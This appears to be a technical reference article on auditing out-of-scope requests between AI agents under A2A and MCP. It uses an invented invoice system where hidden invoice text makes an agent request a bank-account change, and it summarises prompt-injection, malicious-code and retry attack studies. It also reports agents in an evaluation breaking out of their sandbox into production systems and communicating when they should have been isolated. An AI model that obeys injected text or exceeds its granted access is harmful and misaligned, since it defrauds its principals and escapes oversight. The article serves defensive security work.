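# Logging out-of-scope requests between AI agents

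## Agents, requests and audit logs

Logging out-of-scope requests between AI agents means recording each time one agent asks another for something it has no authority to ask for, whether the second agent grants or refuses the request. The practice comes from computer security, where organisations have long logged who tried to open which file or use which account. It matters for AI because companies now connect agents from different makers and let them pass work to one another with no person in between. Little research addresses the practice itself, so much of the advice comes from systems in which people and conventional programs made the requests.

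### Agents and delegation

An agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and takes them through tools or other agents. A tool is any function the model can call, such as one that searches a database, sends an email or makes a payment. A model without tools can only suggest steps for a person to carry out. It also has to guess the state of systems it cannot see. A writer for the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent standards, warns that a wrong guess can waste hours of the person's time.

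Every agent acts on the authority of a person or organisation, its principal. An agent's scope is the set of operations, resources, purposes and times for which it has authority in a given task. For example, a bookkeeping agent might be authorised to read this month's invoices to match them to orders, but not to open the payroll.

For larger jobs, developers often put one agent, the orchestrator, in charge of dividing the work among others. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*, a post from AGNTCY, an open project that builds identity tools for agents, describes a typical case. An on-call engineer asks an orchestrator to find out why a checkout system has slowed down, and to fix it if that is safe. The orchestrator passes the job to a specialist agent. The specialist reads logs and monitoring data and finds that restarting the payments service would fix the problem, but it has to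 stop there because a restart needs the engineer's approval.

In this case, the engineer delegated authority to the orchestrator, which delegated it to the specialist. Such a sequence of principals and agents is called a delegation chain. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol, a standard described below, write that sub-agents should get narrower authority than their parent, but they also note that existing servers rely on pasted keys and long-lived tokens. AGNTCY points out that an agent with a broad credential can pass every identity check and still access far more than its task requires.

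### The path of a request

A request between agents, or from an agent to a tool, goes through roughly the same steps whatever the software:

1. The caller writes the request and attaches a credential, usually a token that identifies it.
2. The request arrives at an enforcement point, the software that stands between caller and receiver and applies the decision to allow or refuse. It checks who the caller is and, as far as it can tell what the caller wants, whether the caller may have it.
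3. If the request fails the check, the enforcement point returns an error and the receiver may never see the request. If it passes, the receiver gets it.
4. The receiver interprets the request and does the work. It may call tools or further agents on the way, and each call is a new request with its own checks.
5. The result or the refusal goes back to the caller, which may then report it, try again, or ask for more authority.

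Some enforcement points are gateways, separate programs through which all traffic passes. One example is agentgateway, an open project that handles routing, policy and monitoring at the boundary of an agent system, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). Other enforcement points are part of the receiver's own server. A system can have both, so the receiver may still refuse a request that the gateway let through.

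### A2A and MCP

Two open protocols have become common for these exchanges. Agent2Agent (A2A) covers requests from one agent to another, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) covers requests from an agent to tools and data. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) explains that both meet a commercial need, because companies build agents on different models and platforms and do not want to custom-build every connection.

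Google launched A2A in April 2025 and gave it that June to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Version 1.0, the first stable version, came out in March 2026, and version 1.0.1 followed in May. In December 2025, the Linux Foundation had announced the Agentic AI Foundation with Anthropic, OpenAI, Block and other companies. The new foundation sits within the Linux Foundation, and its stated purpose is neutral governance, so that no single vendor controls a protocol its competitors also depend on. It already hosted MCP when A2A moved there on 17 August 2026.

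*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, reduces the protocol to four objects. An Agent Card is a file that identifies an agent and describes what it can do and how to reach it. A Message is a single communication, made of parts that hold text, a file, a link or structured data. A Task is the unit of work, with an identifier, a history and a state such as working, completed or rejected. An Artifact is the output of a task.

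A2A treats the receiving agent as opaque. The caller sees its card, a task identifier and a series of states, but not its tools, memory or plan, so the caller's records cannot show what the receiver did. A receiver may also answer a simple request with a Message and open no Task, which leaves no task identifier to search for later. The role label on a message can also mislead. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines the role "user" to mean only that the message went from client to server, so in a chain of agents the "user" is often another program.

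AGNTCY also points out that neither a Task nor a Message in A2A has a field that names what the caller wants done, so the receiver has to work it out from the content, which is often free text. AGNTCY builds software to fill this gap and so has an interest in it, but Google Cloud's published list of message fields supports the point. A2A does require a check of the caller's authority on every operation, such as sending a message or reading a task, but leaves the rules for that check to whoever runs the agent. The official A2A library for Go, documented on pkg.go.dev, provides one error for a caller without valid credentials and another for a caller that lacks permission. The developer has to decide when the second applies.

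The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is more explicit, because a request to use a tool names that tool. The current version, called 2026-07-28 after its release date, also puts the tool's name in the request's header, so that a gateway can authorise the call without reading the body. A server that checks authority can answer a call that exceeds the caller's permissions with an error listing the permissions required, but MCP's draft authorisation rules make checking optional. When the maintainers announced the July version, they counted close to half a billion downloads a month across the main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). They aim to publish the next version on 30 March 2027.

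AGNTCY's checkout example shows the difference between the two protocols. Every enforcement point is currently an MCP server checking a named tool, and nothing is enforced between the orchestrator and the specialist. An out-of-scope request from one agent to another may therefore go unnoticed until the receiver tries to act on it, several tool calls later. AGNTCY proposes an A2A extension that would let callers declare the intended operation in advance, but nobody has registered one yet.

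### Prompt injection

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one sequence of text, and it can confuse the two. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by putting text in a web page, email or document that an agent will read, so that the agent takes the text for an instruction. The attacker can do this with a single sentence, without a password or access to the agent's code.

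The material can also come from another agent. In the second part of the guide, Ghumare cites work by the security company Palo Alto Networks on Agent Cards whose descriptions and example prompts carry injected text into the model of any client that reads them. A cryptographic signature guards against tampering in transit but doesn't stop a publisher from signing a card that contains harmful text, so Ghumare advises developers to treat every card as untrusted input.

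A compromised agent is one whose behaviour an attacker has come to steer. It still holds its own valid credentials, so its requests come from the right program and pass every identity check. Other agents in the chain can recognise these requests only by their content, so the check that matters is the one on authority, which establishes whether the caller is allowed to have what it requests.

Agents also exceed their scope when no attacker is involved. AGNTCY describes an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in which agents were given the legitimate task of solving a security benchmark. They broke out of their isolated test environment and reached production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, looking for anything that would help them finish. An investigator cannot tell from an out-of-scope request alone which of these explanations applies, or whether the cause was a badly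 written instruction.

### Audit logs and debugging traces

Most agent systems already produce many records, the majority of them debugging traces, which follow a request through the software so that engineers can find faults and slow steps. An audit log instead lets someone establish later who asked for what, on whose authority, and what decision followed.

| | Debugging trace | Audit log |
|---|---|---|
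| Purpose | Finding faults and delays | Accounting for requests and decisions |
| Readers | The engineers who run the system | Security staff, managers, auditors and regulators, many of whom had no part in building it |
| Retention | Often days or weeks, and often only a sample of requests | Often months or years, under a policy or a law, with every event of the kinds that the policy names |
| Protection | Engineers can usually change or delete it | Few people have access, and safeguards prevent or reveal later changes |

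The entries on retention and protection describe common practice in computer security, which varies between organisations, and are not findings about agents. Sampling is perhaps the clearest reason a trace is a poor substitute for an audit log. A sample of one request in a hundred can show an engineer why look-ups are slow, but it may leave out the one forbidden request an investigator needs to see.

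Logging in agent protocols has mostly been designed for engineers. The traceability extension in Google's *A2A Extensions*, an optional addition to A2A, records the sequence of steps an agent took so that developers can diagnose faults. A refused request could appear in such a trace as one failed step among many. MCP once had a Logging feature, through which servers sent diagnostic messages to their clients, but its maintainers deprecated it in the July version and advise against using it in new software. However, the A2A project's 2025 documentation, from before version 1.0, recommended detailed logs on both sides of an exchange for "troubleshooting and auditing".

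Large organisations want proper audit records. Model Context Protocol's *2026 MCP roadmap* lists audit trails first among the problems enterprises run into when they deploy MCP, and predicts that most of the remedies will be extensions outside the core protocol. A draft at the IETF, which publishes many internet standards, proposes requirements for A2A in enterprises, including a way to trace the entire history of agents' interactions for compliance and audit. A2A's developers need not adopt the proposal.

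Even a complete log at one point covers only part of a request's path. A request may pass from one agent to another and then through a gateway to a tool server, and Ghumare reports complaints from developers that each layer keeps separate records. The usual remedy is a correlation identifier, a value passed through every step of a task so that someone can join the records afterwards. A2A's task and context identifiers can do this for the A2A steps. The July version of MCP removed the session identifier, so operators who used it to group requests now have to supply their own.

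### An invoice system with three agents

An invented company, for example, processes its suppliers' invoices with three agents. An orchestrator receives each invoice and assigns the work. A reader agent extracts the supplier's name, the amount and the purchase order number. A payments agent has access to the purchase orders, prepares payments, and can change the bank account on file for a supplier. The company authorizes the reader agent to ask the payments agent only to look up purchase orders, so that the reader agent can compare an invoice with what the company ordered. Requests to change a bank account must come from the accounts staff.

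One morning the following happens:

1. An attacker emails an invoice that resembles those of a regular supplier. At the foot of the page, in white letters on a white background, is an instruction to replace the supplier's bank account with a new one before payment.
2. The orchestrator passes the invoice to the reader. A person would see an ordinary page, but the reader's software extracts the hidden lines along with the rest.
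3. The reader's model takes the lines for an instruction and sends the payments agent an A2A message asking for the change. The reader is now a compromised agent.
4. A gateway in front of the payments agent checks the reader's credential, which is genuine. The reader may contact the payments agent, and no field in the message names an operation, so the gateway lets it through.
5. The payments agent works out that the message asks for a change of bank account. It compares this with the reader's permissions, finds authority for look-ups only, and refuses. It makes no call to the accounting system.
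6. The reader carries on. It looks up the purchase order, as it may, and returns the extracted figures to the orchestrator.

The accounts staff notice nothing unusual, because the supplier's bank details are unchanged and the invoice moves on to approval with the others. But the reader will open the next invoice too, and the attacker may have sent more than one. If the company had given the reader overly broad permissions, the same message would have redirected the supplier's next payment without triggering a refusal.

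An engineer would want to know why the reader sent that message. The security team would want to find other invoices with the same hidden text, and the head of accounts would want to confirm that no bank details had changed. A year later, an auditor might ask whether the limit on the reader had worked. None of them knows about the request when it is refused, so the company has to decide what its systems should record about it, and for whom.

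## What counts as an out-of-scope request

A request is in scope only if it meets three conditions together. The principal must have the authority to do what the request asks for, the caller must have received that authority by delegation, and the present task must need it. If P, D and T stand for the sets of requests that meet each condition, the caller's scope S is their intersection:

S = P ∩ D ∩ T

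A request that falls outside any one of these sets is out of scope.

### Applying the three conditions

Suppose that a clerk in the invoice company's accounts department starts a task, which is to match one supplier's invoice to its purchase order. The clerk is the principal. The reader agent has permission to ask the payments agent for purchase orders. Four requests from the reader would come out as follows:

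| Request | May the clerk do it? | Has the reader received the authority? | Does the task need it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order named on the invoice | Yes | Yes | Yes | In scope |
| Look up another supplier's order | Yes | Yes | No | Out of scope |
| Change the supplier's bank account | Yes | No | No | Out of scope |
| Look up the order named on the invoice, when it belongs to a confidential project closed to the clerk | No | Yes | Yes | Out of scope |

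The confidential order is the easiest of these to overlook, because the reader's permission covers all purchase orders and the task does need this one. But a clerk who isn't allowed to see the order could bypass the company's access rules by getting it through an agent. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) note in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, that a company may give an agent tools that some of the agent's users have no right to use.

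When authority passes through several agents, each can pass on only what it has, so D can shrink at every step but never grow. Surapani and colleagues call this narrowing attenuation. In their example, a retrieval agent that receives part of a summarising job should not inherit permission to write.

"Scope" has a narrower meaning in OAuth, the standard behind MCP's access tokens, where it refers to a named permission such as "files.read". Surapani and colleagues point out that such a permission doesn't specify the purpose of the task, which documents it concerns, who may receive the result, or when the task ends. A caller can therefore hold every OAuth scope a server requires and still make an out-of-scope request in the sense defined above.

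### Standing and task-bound authority

AGNTCY separates standing authority, which an agent has regardless of its task, from task-bound authority, which it has only for one task. The reader agent's general permission to look up purchase orders is standing authority. Permission to read one particular order until the agent has matched a particular invoice would be task-bound.

Software can already enforce standing authority. In AGNTCY's system, administrators write rules that list the tools an agent may call and mark any that need a person's approval. The system checks these rules at each call, so a change applies from the next call, even if the agent's token has not expired.

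Task-bound authority is still mostly a design. AGNTCY has published a sample credential that would list the person who approved the action, the agents in the delegation chain, the A2A task identifier, the permitted actions and resources, and an expiry time. A cryptographic key would tie the credential to its holder. AGNTCY's identity service does not issue such credentials yet, and A2A lets implementers decide what an approval covers and how long it lasts. A server still could not use this credential to check the purpose of a call, because the person who delegates a task states its objective in ordinary prose.

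The access controls that Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer for agents on their cloud platforms have a similar gap. Surapani and colleagues found that these controls restrict which tools or services an agent can reach but don't record which user's task justifies a call. They add that a call that was proper early in a long task may be improper later, and that a token may remain valid after the task has finished.

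In practice, most systems check the caller's standing permissions but not what the task requires. If the reader agent asks for another supplier's order, such a system will class the request as in scope. Someone has to compare the request with the task afterwards to find that it was out of scope.

### Granted and refused requests

Whether a request is in scope and whether the receiver grants it are separate matters, which gives four combinations:

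| | Granted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| **In scope** | The reader asks for the order named on the invoice, and the payments agent returns it. | The reader asks for the same order, but the payments agent mistakes this for a request to alter the order and refuses. |
| **Out of scope** | The reader passes on the hidden instruction, and the payments agent changes the supplier's bank account. | The reader passes on the hidden instruction, and the payments agent refuses. |

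An out-of-scope request that the receiver grants is the most dangerous of the four, because it does harm immediately and nothing marks it as unusual. An enforcement point that recognised the request as out of scope would normally have refused it. The request succeeds because the check was missing, too permissive or mistaken, and for the same reason it won't appear in any list of violations the check produces.

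A log that records only refusals therefore omits all of these cases. If the log is empty at the end of the month, the agents may have stayed within their scope, or the checks may have let everything through. The company can tell which happened only if it also records the requests its agents granted and compares them with what each caller was entitled to ask for.

Refusing an in-scope request does less damage, but it delays the invoice, and after enough delays somebody may give the reader wider permissions to stop the interruptions. Surapani and colleagues warn of a related effect, in which people who must confirm too many actions start to approve them mechanically or grant a broad permission to avoid being asked again. They want evaluations of access controls to count wrongful denials as well as prevented attacks.

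### The confused deputy

One well-known way for an out-of-scope request to succeed is through a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority to do for a caller what the caller may not do itself. The term comes from Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident some eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers:

1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a system directory. The compiler wrote usage statistics to a file there, so the staff gave it permission to write files in that directory.
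2. The same directory held the company's billing records.
3. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file.
4. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which found that the compiler had permission to write in the directory and allowed it. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority and no way to specify which one it was using. It had permission from the system to write its statistics and permission from the user to write the user's output. Tymshare added a command for choosing between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two sources, and some kinds of authority did not involve files.

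Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and gives its holder the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for that file, and so could not give the compiler one.

The case also shows that an access log can lack information an investigator needs. The operating system's rules allowed the write, so a log of its decisions would have shown an ordinary successful write by the compiler. An investigator would have needed a record that the user supplied the file name.

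In the invoice system, the payments agent could become the deputy. If it acts on the reader's message with its own credential, the accounting system receives a request to change a bank account from a program that is allowed to make such changes. Surapani and colleagues describe a nearly identical case. A user authorises an orchestrator to summarise invoices in an inbox, and one email contains text that asks for a payment. The orchestrator passes the job to a finance agent without mentioning that its own authority was read-only. The payment tool then receives a valid credential and makes the payment.

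They see several differences between an agent and Tymshare's compiler. An agent's decision depends on its prompt and can vary from one run to the next, authority is spread over more parties, and the harmful request arrives inside a document instead of as an explicit command. Capabilities would help here too, but the review found no agent framework that enforces them from end to end. A capability that covered a whole email service would still allow far too much.

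### Forms of refusal

A receiving agent can refuse a request in several ways, and only some of them indicate that the request was out of scope. A single column marked "refused" does not distinguish between them.

The clearest signs of an out-of-scope request are errors that a server returns before any work begins. The A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* has separate errors for failed authentication and denied authorisation, usually HTTP status codes 401 and 403. An expired token produces a 401 even when the request was within scope, so a 403 is much better evidence of an out-of-scope request.

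A server may also report a denial as "not found". Under the specification, it should give the same answer whether a task does not exist or the caller is not allowed to see it. Ghumare explains that a caller could otherwise discover which tasks exist by trying identifiers. As a result, the caller can log only that the task was not found, and only the server can record the real reason.

Once A2A work is under way, a refusal may appear as a task state. Google Cloud's reference defines REJECTED as the agent's decision not to perform the task, made either at the start or later, when the agent finds that it can't or won't continue. The status can include an explanatory message but has no field for a coded reason, so somebody has to read the message to tell a rejection for lack of authority from one for lack of skill. REJECTED is also final, and Ghumare explains that a caller cannot send further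 messages to a task in that state. A caller that tries again has to open a new task with a new identifier, so repeated attempts will not appear under a single task.

An agent pauses its task and enters the AUTH_REQUIRED state when it needs a credential or a person's approval to continue. It must normally explain what it needs. The caller can supply the credential or approval, dispute the request or turn it down. If the caller is an agent working for someone else, it can pause its own task and pass the request up the chain until it reaches a person. AGNTCY and Ghumare present the state as new in version 1.0, but the A2A Project's 2025 specification already included it for agents that needed a second set of credentials.

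An AUTH_REQUIRED state does not prove that the caller asked for anything improper, because the receiver may be the one that lacks authority. The protocol's designers also want an agent to stop and ask when it reaches the limit of its authority, so a company that counted every pause as a violation would be counting agents that behaved as intended. Pausing does not itself authorize the request, and the working draft of the specification adds that an approval obtained this way does not automatically cover later messages in the same task.

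MCP's error for missing permissions is a 403 named "insufficient_scope". Model Context Protocol's draft rules describe a "step-up" procedure for a client that receives it:

1. It reads the missing permissions from the error.
2. It adds them to those it has already requested.
3. It asks for a new token that covers the combined set.
4. It retries the call, a few times at most.

A client acting for a user should normally try to gain the missing permission and retry, while one acting on its own behalf may give up. A refusal followed by a successful retry is therefore routine in MCP, but a compromised agent collecting permissions could produce the same sequence with the same error. The draft advises clients to track their attempts to gain permissions, mainly to prevent endless retries.

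Under the older standards of the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an agent that declined an action sent a dedicated "refuse" message that identified the action and gave a reason. A language model more often declines in prose. For example, an agent can reply "I can only help with purchase orders" in an ordinary A2A message with no task attached, and software that searches for error codes and rejected tasks will miss the refusal.

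A refusal in prose is also weak evidence that the agent did nothing. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes AgentTrust, an open-source tool that sends test requests to an agent and compares the agent's replies with a trace of the tools it used. In one pattern, an agent politely declines a request after calling tools it never declared. Red Hat gives no figures for how often this happens. AgentTrust's tests also use "scope" to mean what the receiving agent claims it can do, not the caller's authority.

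Partial compliance is harder to classify. An agent might ask a payments agent for a purchase order and the supplier's bank details in one message. The payments agent might send the order, leave out the bank details and mark the task as completed. The message contained two requests, one granted and one refused, so a single log entry for the whole message would be wrong about one of them.

A caller learns least when it gets no response. The receiver may have ignored the request, lost it or crashed. It may also have done the work, since an A2A agent can receive an approval by another route and continue without waiting for the caller. According to the A2A specification, a caller without an open connection may miss the update. A caller that gets no response should therefore record the outcome as unknown.

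### The missing operation field

Deciding whether a request is out of scope requires knowing what the caller asked for, which is hard in A2A because a message has no field for the operation. An agent can list on its Agent Card the permissions required for each skill, A2A's named unit of work. But the skill's name never appears in the request, so an enforcement point cannot match the request to those permissions.

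The inference can easily go wrong. Suppose the hidden text on the invoice had led the reader to write, "Please make sure the supplier's record matches this invoice before payment." The payments agent might take this as a harmless request to compare the record with the invoice, or as a request to replace the details in the record with those on the invoice. Two people reading the log might also disagree. The label "out of scope" is therefore often an interpretation in A2A traffic, and a different model could interpret the same message differently.

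Under AGNTCY's proposed extension, the reader's message would include both its text and a declaration of the skill, the intended actions and the resources concerned, for example "look up purchase order", "read" and the order number. A gateway could check the declaration against its rules without interpreting the text. The payments agent would then compare the declaration with the apparent request in the text, and would reject the message or pause for approval if the request went further.

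Such a declaration comes from the caller, which may be compromised, so AGNTCY insists that the declaration may only narrow what the caller could already do. If d is the set of requests that the declaration covers, the receiver should allow at most S ∩ d. A compromised reader that declared a change of bank account would gain nothing, because the change is already outside its scope. If the receiver instead took the declaration as proof of authority, any agent could give itself more authority by filling in a field.

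The compromised reader could also declare a look-up but ask for the change of bank account in the text. The gateway would let this through, and the payments agent would have to notice the mismatch. Noticing it would still depend on a model's reading of the text, but the agent could compare the text with an explicit declaration, and an investigator could do the same later. An agent that does not support the extension would ignore the declaration and behave as it does now.

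The A2A Project's 2025 guide to extensions describes a type of extension that requires every message to follow a set format. A company could use one to stop its own agents from sending requests as free text. The project's list of examples includes an extension that routes requests by declared capability, but its purpose is to find a suitable agent. Information used to route a request doesn't show that the sender is allowed to have what it asks for.

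### Hard cases

An out-of-scope request can be helpful. Suppose the reader notices that an invoice duplicates one from last month and asks the payments agent to hold the payment. The company would probably be glad, but nobody gave the reader authority over payments, so the request is out of scope. The term describes the reader's authority and doesn't imply wrongdoing. "Process this invoice" could be read to include catching duplicates. Surapani and colleagues observe that instructions of this sort state a goal without stating which operations are allowed, and agents fill in the rest. Our definition leaves that choice to the people who delegate, so the payments agent should decline or ask for approval. The accounts staff can widen the reader's permissions if they like the idea.

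A request may also be out of scope because of its purpose, even if the operation and the resource are both permitted. Suppose hidden text told the reader to look up the order on an invoice so that it could pass the price to a competitor. A check on the caller's permissions could not detect that purpose; only the origin of the instruction would reveal it. The payments agent would log an ordinary look-up, and an investigator who later found the hidden text would have to reclassify it.

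Several in-scope requests can add up to something that nobody authorised. Over a month, the reader might look up hundreds of orders, each for a genuine invoice, and end up with a full picture of what the company pays its suppliers. Surapani and colleagues compare this to an old problem with statistical databases, where someone could uncover protected facts through a series of individually harmless queries. They also give the example of an agent that reads a sensitive file and then sends an email, when it is allowed to do both. Judging each request separately misses these cases, so scope has to include limits on sequences and totals, such as a ban on sending email after reading certain files. They consider the lack of limits on what agents may accumulate one of the two main gaps in existing systems.

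A request can be out of scope because of the channel it uses, whatever it asks for. Suppose the company allows the reader and the payments agent to communicate only through the gateway, and the reader leaves the payments agent a note in a shared folder. Even if the note only requests an ordinary purchase order, it is out of scope because nobody authorised the reader to use the folder for this purpose. The gateway's log would contain no trace of the note, because it bypassed the gateway. The messages that supposedly isolated agents exchanged on a message board during the OpenAI evaluation were also out of scope, because those agents should not have been in contact at all.

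## Why refused requests help to detect misuse and compromise

When the payments agent refuses to change the supplier's bank account, no money moves, and the company might see little reason to keep a record of the request. The argument that refusals help to detect compromised or misused agents has four premises:

1. Compromised or misused agents make out-of-scope requests.
2. A refusal stops the request but not the agent that made it.
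3. Such requests are more common from compromised agents than from healthy ones.
4. Someone can act on the signal in time.

Experiments on AI agents support the first two fairly well. The evidence for the other two comes mostly from older work on computer networks and industrial alarms. No one seems to have published measurements of how often healthy agents have requests refused.

### Attacks from one agent to another

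An attacker who manipulates one agent often needs another, because the agent that reads outside documents may lack the tool the attacker wants to use. In the invoice system, for example, the reader cannot change a bank account, so the hidden instruction works only if the payments agent carries it out. Several groups have tested how often agents comply with such requests from other agents.

Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, built chains of agents in which one read an email, a PDF or a web page and passed its output to others, such as a summariser and an editor. The injected text included an instruction for each agent to copy it into the next message. With GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, this text could reach every agent in the chain. Without the copying instruction, it rarely got past the second agent when agents saw only part of the conversation. Stealing data took at least three agents: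 one to read the document, one to fetch the records and one to write the code that sent them out.

They also simulated a town of 50 agents that talked in random pairs. A single infected agent infected all the others by about the eleventh turn if the infecting text also inflated the score that decided which memories an agent recalled. Otherwise, the infection soon died out. Both models are long out of date, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

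*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes attacks on AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three open-source systems for running groups of agents. A user asked the system to open a web page that contained a false error message. The agent that read the page reported the error, and the orchestrator then had the attacker's code run. The tests used two GPT-4o models and two Gemini 1.5 models, with ten runs of each variant. Averaged over the models, the attack succeeded in 45 to 64% of runs, depending on the system, and one combination of model and orchestrator failed every time.

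GPT-4o refused 72% of direct requests to run such code and carried out none of them. When the same request arrived through the web page and another agent's report, systems built on GPT-4o ran the code in 58 to 90% of cases. Triedman and colleagues call this a confused deputy, because the orchestrator mistakes the attacker's text for a report from an agent it trusts.

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, compared the routes more directly. They gave agents access to a computer's command line and tried to make them install malware, using 18 models that were current in mid-2025, among them GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro:

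| How the command reached the agent | Models that ran it at least once |
|---|---|
| In the user's prompt | 17 of 18 |
| Hidden in a document the agent retrieved | 15 of 18 |
| In a request from another agent | 18 of 18 |

One version of Llama 4 resisted the prompt and the document but ran the command when another agent asked. The result suggests that models are less suspicious of other agents than of people, but the 100% figure may overstate how vulnerable they are, because each model had up to 18 runs and a single success was enough to count it as vulnerable. Over 18 runs, a model that gave in 5% of the time would have had a 60% chance of failing the test. The agents' instructions also included very little about security. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, a 2026 review, quotes 82.4% instead, apparently from an earlier version of the study.

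*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tested 14 kinds of attack on six agents that analysed financial documents, with 50 attempts for each kind. Attacks through messages between agents succeeded in 31% of attempts. One of these attacks, which succeeded in 26% of attempts, used injected text to make an agent request work from agents outside the intended delegation path. Such a request is out of scope in the sense used here. The paper reports the highest rate among the three older models it tested, so a typical rate would be lower.

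*AgentLeak* (2026), a test of whether groups of agents leak private data, found that attacks through the agents' coordination succeeded 82.9% of the time. Attacks through prompts and tools succeeded nearly as often, at 79.8% and 78.9%, so the coordination may have added little. The paper also warns that the rates may be this close because of a ceiling in the test.

### The OWASP category

OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, includes "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication" (ASI07) in its top ten for agents. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic Top 10 Survival Guide* describes this risk as a lack of encryption, authentication or "semantic validation" in exchanges between agents, which lets an attacker alter messages, replay them or change an agent's goal. Semantic validation means checking whether a message's content makes sense coming from its sender.

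According to the survey *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), agents often recognise each other by role descriptions and the course of the conversation, both of which an attacker can fake. Cryptographic signatures would help against forged messages, but not against a compromised reader agent, whose credentials are genuine.

The reader's request therefore fits ASI07 only because a check on content was missing. It fits another OWASP category, Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03), at least as well, because ASI03 covers inherited roles and unintentionally delegated authority. A company that sorts its incidents by OWASP code could reasonably file the refused request under either.

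### Attacks that stay within scope

A compromised agent doesn't have to ask for anything out of scope. It can, for example, give a false answer to a question it was supposed to answer. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) placed a malicious agent in a chain of agents that split up a task and pass parts of it on. With the recent model gpt-6.1-sol, two of five attacks on the correctness of the result always succeeded once the task had reached the malicious agent. In both, that agent could determine the final output directly, in one case by rewriting the task.

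The reader could do the same by reporting a higher amount than the one on the invoice. A log of refusals cannot detect this kind of attack, because no receiver would have grounds to refuse. The company would have to catch the error by comparing the amount with the purchase order.

This weakens the argument less when permissions are narrow. If the reader may only look up purchase orders, an attacker who wants to redirect a payment has to make it request something outside its permissions. Refusals are therefore most informative in companies that have already narrowed their agents' permissions.

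### What an agent does after a refusal

The payments agent's refusal doesn't stop the reader agent, which may still have the hidden text in its context. Triedman and colleagues describe runs in which a refusal made no difference. In one, AutoGen's coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote some itself. It added a comment saying that nobody should execute the code, but another agent then did. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings beside it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which told it to go ahead. The refusal and the warnings could have been found, but nobody outside the system was looking for them.

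A caller can also repeat a refused request. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes attempts to extract sensitive information from an orchestrator and its sub-agents connected through A2A. One prompt failed in all five trials, but succeeded in three of five when the researchers repeated it up to 15 times per trial. Five trials are far too few for a reliable rate, but the result is roughly consistent with a 6% chance of success per attempt.

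In *AgentWorm* (2026), a study of attacks that spread from agent to agent, one model's safeguards held the attack to a 54% success rate on the first attempt, but up to three automatic retries raised the rate. *AgentWorm* attributes this to randomness in the model's output, which means a model can refuse a request and then grant it a minute later.

Even a small error rate is a problem when attempts cost nothing. Suppose that a compromised agent can ask 20 other agents for something it may not have, and that each wrongly agrees with a probability p of 5%, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n agents agrees is

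1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 20 agents, the caller has a 64% chance of getting at least one to agree. If the company stops the caller at its third refusal, that chance falls to 14%, because one of the first three agents must agree.

| The company stops the caller at | Chance that the caller succeeds |
|---|---|
| The first refusal | 5% |
| The third refusal | 14% |
| The fifth refusal | 23% |
| The tenth refusal | 40% |
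| No point, so it can ask all 20 | 64% |

This arithmetic doesn't apply to a gateway that uses a fixed rule, because it will refuse the same request however often it arrives. That is a good reason to use fixed rules where possible, but A2A's free-text messages often leave the decision to a model. The arithmetic also assumes that the agents' mistakes are independent, which is unlikely. If all 20 ran the same model with the same instructions and always answered alike, the chance of success would remain 5% however many were asked. Real systems are probably somewhere between full independence and identical answers, and an attacker can vary the wording to make the answers less alike.

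Each of the 20 agents sees at most one request from this caller, which looks like an isolated mistake. Only someone who has the records of all 20 can see that the caller made three. Network security has the same problem with attackers who guess passwords from many computers at once. Haugsness (2008), in *Low, slow, distributed SSH username brute forcing*, reported a server that received 216 login attempts in 32 hours from at least 138 addresses. There were never more than 20 attempts an hour in total, so each address stayed below the limit at which common tools would have blocked it. But the attackers were working through user names in order, starting from "aaa", which was obvious to anyone who read the attempts together.

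*Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing* (Javed and Paxson, 2013) describes a method that models how often legitimate users fail to log in, looks for periods when total failures across the site rise above that level, and then works out which sources acted together. To apply this method to agents, a company has to pool refusals from all its receivers before it can search them.

### Healthy agents and the base rate

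An agent can have a request refused for many innocent reasons. Its instructions may be vague, somebody may have changed a permission, or a client may be following MCP's normal procedure for gaining a missing permission. Refusals are useful evidence of compromise only if compromised agents receive more of them than other agents do.

The closest precedent is research on port scans, in which an attacker tries many network addresses to find one that answers. A scanner doesn't know which machines exist, so most of its attempts fail, while ordinary users mostly connect to machines that are there. Jung, Paxson and colleagues used this difference to detect scanners in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2004). After each attempt, their software calculates how many times more likely the result would be from a scanner than from an ordinary user, and combines these ratios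 until the evidence is strong enough to tell which it is. In practice this took four or five attempts.

The same calculation would work for agents if anyone knew their refusal rates. Suppose healthy agents have 5% of their requests refused and compromised agents have 60% refused. Each refusal then multiplies the odds that an agent is compromised by 12, and each granted request multiplies them by about 0.4. If about one agent in a thousand is compromised, three refusals in a row would raise the odds to about 1.7 to 1, and a fourth would raise them to about 21 to 1.

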